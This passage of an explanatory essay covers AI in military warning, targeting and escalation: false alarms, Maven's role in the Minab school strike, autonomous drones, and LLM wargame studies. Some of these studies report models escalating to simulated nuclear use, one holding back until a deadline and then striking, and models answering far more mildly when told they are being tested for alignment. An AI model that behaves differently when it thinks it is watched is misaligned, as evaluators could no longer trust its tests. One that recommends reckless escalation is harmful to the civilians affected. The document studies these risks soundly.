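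The chip failed further along, however, in equipment that sent messages to several command posts, so the missiles on SAC's and the Pentagon's screens came from the same error. The chip inserted 2s at random, which made the screens disagree and the error easier to dismiss than if every screen had shown the same number.

Petrov seems to have had a similar problem. Chatham House reports that he checked the readings from other satellites in the same system and that they matched the alarm. Forden and colleagues mention only the satellite on watch, so it isn't clear what the others contributed. If they did agree, this was weak evidence of an attack, because satellites with the same sensors and software may make the same mistake. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. It viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so glare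 from the sun could not affect both satellites at once, but a fault in any software they shared still could.

A person can also act as a second sensor. Petrov's beliefs about how the United States would start a war did not come from the satellites, so they were a partly independent check on the satellite warning. The operator who approved the shot at the F/A-18 without looking at the evidence added no check, because he would be wrong whenever the computer was.

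### Training on attacks that never happened

The arithmetic of rare events applies to any warning system, whether engineers write its rules or it learns them. But a system that learns also needs examples of what it must recognise. The American satellites compared heat signals with those from earlier Soviet launches, and a learning program could use the same records to recognise a rocket. To recognise a nuclear attack, it would need records of attacks. There are none of a large missile attack on a nuclear power, so developers would have to simulate them. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) lists simulations and records of past engagements among the standard sources of training data for military AI.

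The people who write the simulations have to decide what an attack looks like. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, the program will probably learn something like Petrov's rule and dismiss a report of five. That would have been right in 1983, but it would be disastrous if an enemy did fire five. If they include many small attacks, the program will be more likely to react to a few bright clouds. They can't work out the right mix from the archives.

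Testing has the same weakness, because a claim that a program detects 99% of attacks would mean 99% of simulated attacks. The program may even have learned a shortcut, such as spotting simulated signals because they are cleaner than those from a real sensor. If a simulated attack reached the live system by mistake, as in the 1979 scenario, a program trained on such simulations would probably be highly confident that the attack was real. To catch the error, someone would have to check whether the data came from a sensor.

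Developers can measure false alarms on real data, because there are plenty of days without an attack. But the program would have to run for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm before they could be 95% confident that false alarms occurred on fewer than one day in a thousand. Even then, a crisis might produce more false alarms, because more aircraft would be in the air and more missiles on the move.

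Machine learning could still help filter out familiar false alarms. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of satellite observations of natural phenomena. A program trained on those observations might recognise glare from clouds more reliably than hand-written rules do.

For shorter-range defences, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) consider an AI aid that helps a ship defend itself in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. In their analysis, bad training data can let an enemy attack get through or lead to an attack on someone who is not hostile.

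Finding the cause of an error may also be harder in a learned system. In 1980 engineers traced the false missile warnings to a single chip, but a learned program's mistake may come from thousands of its adjustable numbers acting together. Errors in hand-written software can't always be explained either. For example, NORAD never reproduced the failure of November 1979.

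## What does machine learning change in the choice of targets?

An air-defence crew reacts to something that seems to be heading its way, while an attacking force has to search for targets. Several armed forces now use machine learning for part of that search. An army doesn't have to decide within seconds whether to bomb a building that has stood in the same place for years, but if it wants to hit a thousand such targets in a day, it leaves itself little time to decide on each one.

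### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". Satellites, drones and intercepted messages supply the data. Analysts pick out objects of interest, planners check them against intelligence records and rank them, lawyers and commanders review the list, and a crew launches the weapon, which then has to find the target. Militaries now use machine learning at several of these steps, and the unfamiliar cases differ at each one.

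Developers train recognition programs to mark objects in images by using thousands of pictures of categories such as "military truck" or "person", as International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains. A program might encounter something unfamiliar, such as a farm trailer stacked with irrigation pipes, which looks like a rocket launcher from above. If the program marks it as one, the farmer becomes a possible target. An enemy can exploit the same weakness by using a decoy launcher to make the attacker waste a missile. If the program misses a real launcher, that launcher can go on firing.

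Other programs combine many sources and nominate targets. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. In a demonstration described by KTVZ, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how it identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for commanders to consider, a job that used to take eight or nine systems. Buildings whose use has changed are a difficult case for these programs. If a barracks has become a clinic but the database still lists it as a barracks, the program receives an ordinary entry for a barracks. The farm trailer looks slightly odd in its picture, but the clinic's entry shows no sign of the change. The clinic may appear near the top of the commander's list, with a file that looks complete.

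Guidance software steers the weapon in its last seconds. Usually an operator has marked the target on a video image, and the software keeps the weapon pointed at it. If smoke drifts across the view or a van parks in front, the software may follow the wrong object. Nobody has time to review a mistake at this stage, though an analyst or a lawyer may still catch one in recognition or ranking.

### The school in Minab

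On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry.

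The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

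The outdated entry went into Maven with other candidates, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

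The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or they showed the site and nobody recognised a school, a problem that newer images would not have solved.

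The strike and the deaths are well established, although the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The claim that staff relied too heavily on AI comes from unnamed officials. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that his forces use AI tools to sift data in the war, but insists that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Newswav's *Congress Calls for Oversight Following Reports US Military Is Using AI*. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, quotes the senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting there, though she wanted to know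 for certain.

The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike might settle the matter, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to delay it until after the elections.

According to the officials, Maven contributed by quickly passing a wrong database entry to people who thought it had been checked. A wrong entry can also mislead planners who use paper files, so even if this account is right, Minab is not a clear case of a learned program misjudging something unfamiliar.

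They also had fewer colleagues to check it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

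### More targets, less checking

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The more targets there are, the less time reviewers have to check each one. Suppose ten teams have 24 hours to review targets. A team can spend 2.4 hours on each target if there are 100 in total, but only about 14 minutes if there are 1,000. Software can compile the list faster, but checking whether a barracks is still a barracks may require finding a recent photograph or calling an expert on the town, which takes as long as before.

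A longer list also includes lower-ranked sites. Suppose 99 of the program's top 100 sites are military, and 95% of the next 900 are. With the same program, striking the top 100 hits one civilian site, while striking all 1,000 hits 46.

After Minab, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The person said these functions have already caught some anomalies. They could help prevent the kind of error that killed the children, provided the contradicting evidence reaches Maven. The analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system, so the new functions might have missed it too.

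Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is easy to understand at fourteen minutes per target, but their testimony doesn't establish what happened at Minab.

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for independent investigations of the Minab strike and a second incident. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that in the second, US forces allegedly called off an operation because intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific contained false information generated by AI. If so, the fault differed from the one at Minab, where the entry had once been true. A checker cannot trace an invented fact to an old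 photograph or outdated record. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

### Lavender and the ranking of people

Programs can also propose people as targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often approved its suggestions with little checking.

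The Israeli military describes its targeting differently. According to Outlook India, it says that data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, while human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who approves a name after a few seconds has still approved it. The disagreement is about how much the officers checked, and neither unnamed witnesses nor a description of official procedure can settle that.

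War itself makes it harder for such a program to tell fighters from civilians. Suppose a program has learned that known fighters often change phones and addresses. Among a million adults, 10,000 are fighters. The program flags 80% of them, or 8,000, and 0.2% of everyone else, or 1,980, so about one in five of the people it flags is a civilian. Then bombing drives families from their homes, and they too start changing phones and addresses. If the program still flags 8,000 fighters but now flags 1% of civilians, or 9,900, more than half the people on its list are civilians. These numbers are invented, not estimates for Lavender, but they show how a distribution shift, here a change in civilians' behavior, can make a list much less accurate even though the program hasn't changed.

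### When the radio link fails

A drone pilot needs a radio link to receive video from the drone and send it commands. Many drones also use satellite navigation such as GPS. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and both sides in Ukraine use jammers heavily.

Ukrainian intelligence believes that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, navigates without GPS by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. A drone that navigates this way may still need a person to choose its target, so resistance to GPS jamming doesn't by itself make it an autonomous weapon.

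When a drone loses its control link, nobody can approve or stop the strike, whatever the official procedure requires, and the drone must follow a default action that its designers chose earlier. It can fly home, but then the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer. It can also continue towards a target that the operator marked before the link failed, or choose a target itself.

Ukraine's defence ministry described the second option in June 2026. Its new interceptor drones can guide themselves to an incoming Shahed, a Russian attack drone, after an operator has selected the target and given the order. A person still chooses the particular object to attack, but the situation can change after that decision. If a drone flying at 120 km/h loses contact a kilometre from its target, it takes another 30 seconds to get there. In that time, someone can walk about 45 metres, far enough to reach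 a truck that had nobody near it when the operator approved the strike. This matters much less for an interceptor chasing a Shahed in the air.

With the third option, the operator approves only an area and a kind of object. According to La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma*, David Petraeus, a former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan have argued that jamming and air defences push both armies toward this option because commanders cannot count on continuous human control.

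### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then selected the target, probably propane tanks.

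Semafor notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that AI was already common in the final stage of strikes that people had planned. It would be new for AI to choose the target itself.

The evidence for that choice varies in strength. Investigators found no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without them could be following a programmed route. The small commercial Nvidia computer shows only that the drone could run recognition software. The stored code is better evidence. The module was unencrypted, and Ukrainian specialists concluded from its contents that the system had learned to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

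The computers the reporters saw came from two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks. For information about the drone that killed three people, the public has to rely on the Ukrainian investigators, who belong to one side of the war. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

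The attack is also poor evidence that the software misrecognised anything. It may have identified the tanks correctly and steered badly, or it may have mistaken something on the wall for a tank. Even perfect recognition might not have saved the people nearby. The developers had chosen a type of target found at ordinary petrol stations, and software trained to find propane tanks may not take account of who is standing beside them.

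A pilot with a working video link could have seen the people and turned away. A Russian pilot might not have done so, since Russian air attacks in which people chose the targets have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians.

### The military case for automation

Armies have good reasons to want these systems. Speed matters most against incoming fire, when waiting for a person can mean letting the missile or drone through. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that calls for serious attention to the risks, accepts that the case for autonomy is serious too. AI can process more information, and faster, than any human team, which helps a force decide and act before its enemy does. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection for much the same reason.

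The argument from speed is less convincing for fixed buildings. American planners had a military reason to strike many sites at once, since they hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. But only the final decision to strike had to be quick. A school that had been separate from the base since about 2017 could have been checked at any time before the war.

Supporters also claim that drones which find their own targets can home in on them more precisely than a human pilot could. The claim is plausible under jamming, because a pilot whose screen has gone blank can't aim. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the New York Times report, repeats it, but neither this article nor the International Business Times account gives hit rates. The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, but one miss is little evidence of how often such drones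 succeed.

If weapons do become more precise, they should kill fewer bystanders, at least when the target is legitimate. Better aim would only have made the strike on the Minab school deadlier. Neither supporters nor critics can show whether AI has saved civilian lives overall without records of which strikes used AI, how it was used and whom they killed. Asked about reportedly AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US department replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

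David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This distinction separates Maven from the drone in Zaporizhzhia quite well. It helps less in judging Maven itself, because a supporting program can largely determine the result if staff assume it has already done their checking.

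### What the Pentagon's own projects reported

On 14 October 2026, GAO, which had examined NORAD's false alarms decades earlier, published a review of how the Pentagon develops AI. It surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 projects under way. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results.

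Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. This is not necessarily bad news, because a team that has found a risk can work on it, and the other four teams may have looked less carefully. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's non-binding 2021 guidelines for responsible AI, though most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

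Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. This is the most worrying answer for a learned system, because a distribution shift only appears in use. A recognition program may pass every test and then make mistakes in a region where farmers carry pipes on trailers. If nobody records those mistakes, the developers will go on believing the test results.

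Some projects were at an early stage, so those officials may have been asked too soon. Ten projects are also too few to show that three in ten of the Pentagon's AI systems will go unmonitored.

The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon nevertheless agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and define its AI oversight office's duties more clearly, but it had carried out neither by 22 October.

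## Could automated reactions start or widen a war?

The failures described so far involved one side's machines and the people who relied on them. In a crisis between two armed states, each side's systems would also react to the other's. Even if each response were reasonable on its own, together they could start a conflict that neither state wanted, faster than people can follow.

### How two moderate rules can add up to a war

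Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drone boats. Each programs its boats to answer the other side's last move with 10% more force, which seems firm but measured. One boat fires a warning shot, and the other side replies. If the shot counts as 1 unit of force, then:

force after n replies = 1.1^n

The eighth reply is about twice as strong as the first shot, and the 25th is nearly eleven times as strong. Governments exchanging one move a day would take almost a month to reach the 25th reply, and someone would probably call the other side before then. Boats that reply every four seconds would reach it in 100 seconds.

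Whether the exchange grows depends on both sides' rules. If side A multiplies the force of the last move by a, and side B multiplies it by b, each pair of replies multiplies it by a × b. The exchange grows if that product is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.85, the product is 0.935, so the incident fades even though A always replies with more force than B just used.

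Neither country can work this out from its own software, because it doesn't know the other's rule. If A tests its boats against a simulated opponent with b = 0.85, every incident in the tests will fade, but if the real opponent uses 1.1, incidents involving the same boats will escalate rapidly. This is a distribution shift, and A may not discover it until its boats meet the real opponent in the strait.

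Retaliation can escalate even when each side tries to match the other exactly. If both fleets match whatever force they detect, but their sensors overestimate it by 10%, each response will be 10% larger than the last, as before. The first move doesn't have to be real either, as the false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 showed.

Real forces face some limits that this model lacks. Boats run out of ammunition, reinforcements take hours to arrive, and commanders can set a ceiling on force above which the software needs approval. A ceiling at twice the original force would hold the eighth reply for approval, about half a minute into the exchange. But a fleet that stops at its ceiling is vulnerable to one that keeps firing, so each side has a reason to set its ceiling higher than the other's.

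### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a documented case of automated systems reacting to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report, the two US market regulators traced the crash partly to a program selling a very large batch of futures, which are contracts tied to the value of a share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster as the market fell.

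Each rule made sense on an ordinary day. Selling in proportion to volume usually keeps a big seller from flooding a quiet market, and holding contracts only briefly limits a fast trader's risk. No firm had designed the feedback between the programs, though others have disputed how much that one sale contributed to the crash.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds during the crash, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled the trades with the most absurd prices. A war could not end this way, because nobody can pause two navies at once or undo the sinking of a ship.

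Markets are also a poor analogy because a crisis between states would usually unfold more slowly than a trading session, since most military moves require ships, aircraft or troops to travel. The analogy fits best where automated forces already face each other at close range, as in the strait.

RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger in a wargame for a 2020 report on deterrence. The human players in this simulated conflict commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of restraint. A crew may turn their ship away to offer a way out, but software may register only the new heading. In the strait, B's restraint helps only if A's boats detect it.

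The people who designed and played the RAND game had to imagine how the machines would behave, so the game is evidence of what experts expect from such a crisis, not of how real systems would interact.

### Eight nations run by one language model

More recent wargames use actual language models as players. In a real crisis, these models would probably advise officials rather than trigger military action themselves. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that developers are already building applications to help senior officials plan for scenarios and develop courses of action. Advice takes minutes or hours instead of seconds, but if two governments each follow a model's advice about the other's last move, they form the same kind of loop as the boats.

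Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential early study of this kind in 2024. As Elbaum and Panter describe it, a single language model played all eight invented nations in each simulation, and each nation had its own history and objectives. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. A language model then summarised the consequences, and the next day began from that summary. The researchers tried three opening situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times.

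All five models in the study escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The simulated nations tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the better-rated ones. This fits the idea that RLHF encourages restraint, but one model isn't enough evidence to establish that. All five models are now several generations old.

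### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the superpowers of the early Cold War. One power had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

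The models chose their moves from a ladder of 30 rungs, an idea Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight rungs are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. The next 11 run from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The top ten are nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received only descriptions of the rungs, without numbers.

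On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew the higher move was unintended.

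No model chose a concession. The mildest move any of them made, returning to the starting positions, accounted for 6.9% of all choices. After one side made a nuclear-level move, which could be a signal, a threat or a strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models therefore usually did not show the kind of restraint that makes an incident in the strait fade.

The rules partly explain this. A side that concedes while its opponent attacks automatically loses territory. One scenario also includes a warning that backing down will cause allies to defect one after another, and another includes a warning that it will bring challenges around the world. A model that plays to win has little reason to concede under those conditions, whatever it might advise a real government to do.

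### Does "95%" mean nuclear threats or nuclear use?

Accounts of the study use the 95% figure for different things. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear threats in the opening sentence and, in a quotation from Payne, to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield.

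Both figures are in the paper:

| What happened in the game | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear signal or went higher | 100% |
| Both sides did so | 95% |
| At least one side reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike or went higher | 95% |
| At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went higher | 76% |

The 95% figure is correct for signalling by both sides. The paper also gives it for nuclear use, but there it may be too high, because two of the rungs above a limited strike are only threats. Payne records three occasions when a side made such a threat although the nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If those were three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games (81%), not 20.

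The figure also counts games rather than sides. 32 of the 42 sides, or about three-quarters, reached the rung for a limited strike or went higher. This is how the paper can call nuclear use less common than nuclear signalling while giving 95% for both.

Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a simulated accident raised it to full-scale nuclear war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two cases as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text makes clear that they were not.

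### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

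Its opponents failed to predict the change. Payne describes one game in which GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. On turn 19, Gemini cited that record and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered multiple nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated into full-scale war. Gemini's forecast failed because the 18 earlier turns contained no example of what GPT-5.2 would do when time was about to run out. The dam controller's rule would fail in a great flood for much the same reason.

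The deadlines came with different stories, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. In one scenario, the models read that a failure to strike first meant "certain destruction" and that success required nuclear action. In another, they read that all options must be considered. A model that escalates after reading this may be doing what the text suggested. But GPT-5.2 also reached the rung for a limited strike in both of its games about mining rights, where the text set a deadline and did not mention nuclear weapons. Those games are better evidence for the effect of the deadline itself, though there were only two of them.

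If the effect is real, it matters a great deal in emergencies, where time is short. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded it was the most restrained of the three models.

### Compared with people, and with themselves

No people played in Payne's games, so the results don't show that people would have done better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes the study as finding, more mildly, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on changes in the scenario. The game also had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have escalated as far as Payne's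 models did.

Language models also give inconsistent answers. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording the description of a military crisis, or running the same description again, changed the models' decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country had to decide and how the text framed the danger. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

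A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. That second share was 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An official who asked DeepSeek only once would not have known that the next answer might be quite different.

A model can be consistent without being cautious, though. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

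The models' answers varied greatly with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two studies used different scenarios, models and definitions of aggression, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the contrast is a reason not to generalise from either.

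### Why one study finds 95% and another under 2%

In the benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. That seems impossible to reconcile with nuclear use in most of Payne's games. Part of the explanation is that small risks add up over a game's many decisions, as errors would over 30 gate movements at the dam. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 30 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, then:

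chance of at least one use in 30 decisions = 1 − 0.98^30 = 45%

Repetition alone would therefore bring nuclear use into nearly half the games. Interaction between the sides can explain a higher rate, because the decisions in a game aren't independent. Each side responds to the other's last moves, so a nuclear threat on turn 6 makes turn 7 more dangerous. A benchmark of single questions can't measure that effect, because no answer changes the next question.

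The studies also used different models, rules and instructions, so the calculation doesn't prove that repetition and interaction explain the whole gap.

### Small changes with large effects

If a model's answers depend so much on the set-up, a better set-up might make them safer. Elbaum and Panter tested this by repeating Rivera's game, from the calm opening, with the small model Mistral-7B. They scored each nation's actions on a scale from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. They lowered the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, or added short instructions to the prompt.

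| Set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, though the original set-up had produced few. It averaged 0.08 per nation in each simulation, or about six across eight nations and ten runs. Escalation still rose over the 14 days in every set-up, but less steeply.

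Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, although they chose it because it had little safety training and should have been hard to restrain. Their score also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A model that proposed peace talks in response to every invasion would get an excellent score but be of little use to a government under attack. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good.

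Changing the language of the prompt can matter as much as changing the instructions. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, the rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. When the country was about to lose, the language made little difference, with rates of 97% in English and 90% in Japanese.

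The language the model reasoned in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a separate test, Touchent told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93% when Claude reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often mentioned civilian deaths and moral duty, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims, which is plausible but hard to check without access to the training data.

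Switching languages doesn't reliably prevent launches. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition. When its country was winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate was 53% in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. Under the game's rules, a launch also guaranteed victory, risked no retaliation and carried no penalty, and the prompt stated that the model's leaders expected it to win. A high launch rate may therefore show that a model was following the rules of a game. Touchent chose the format partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

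### Models that answer differently in a test

A model's behaviour in a simulation is informative only if it resembles its behaviour in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. Each scenario set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost to either high or low. Half the runs began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." Adding it reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a fall in all 20 models.

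The reasons behind the answers also seemed to change. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the chance of success counted for less, and it isn't clear that civilian deaths counted for more.

Chupilkin stresses that this doesn't establish deception, and a person might also answer more gently after hearing that an examiner was interested in human values. Either way, a ministry that states the purpose of a safety test in its prompt may approve an adviser that is more willing to recommend war in daily use than it was in the test.

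Laboratory tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that is told it is playing a board game may recommend a launch that it would not recommend to a real official. Test results can therefore be too reassuring or too alarming, depending on the prompt's description of the test.

### Does the escalation come from the model or from the game?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models provides data about the models and very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They would rather use the models to write scenarios, answer players' questions and analyse the records of games between people.

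Panda and Reddie also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts discuss accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and the archives used to train models rarely include their private doubts. If this is right, the models were trained on many examples of standing firm and few of backing down.

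League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the rules of the game instead. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely rather than choosing from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

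League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. Their result still weakens any claim that language models escalate regardless of the circumstances. They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one model, varying only whether the players have a fixed goal and whether they choose from a list. That would be an easy way to settle part of the dispute.

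Neither the rules nor a fixed disposition in the model can account for everything. Different models behaved very differently under the same rules. In the benchmark, the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The same model also behaved differently with a deadline, a different language or a single added sentence. A model's training seems to determine how it responds to a situation, and the prompt sets much of that situation.

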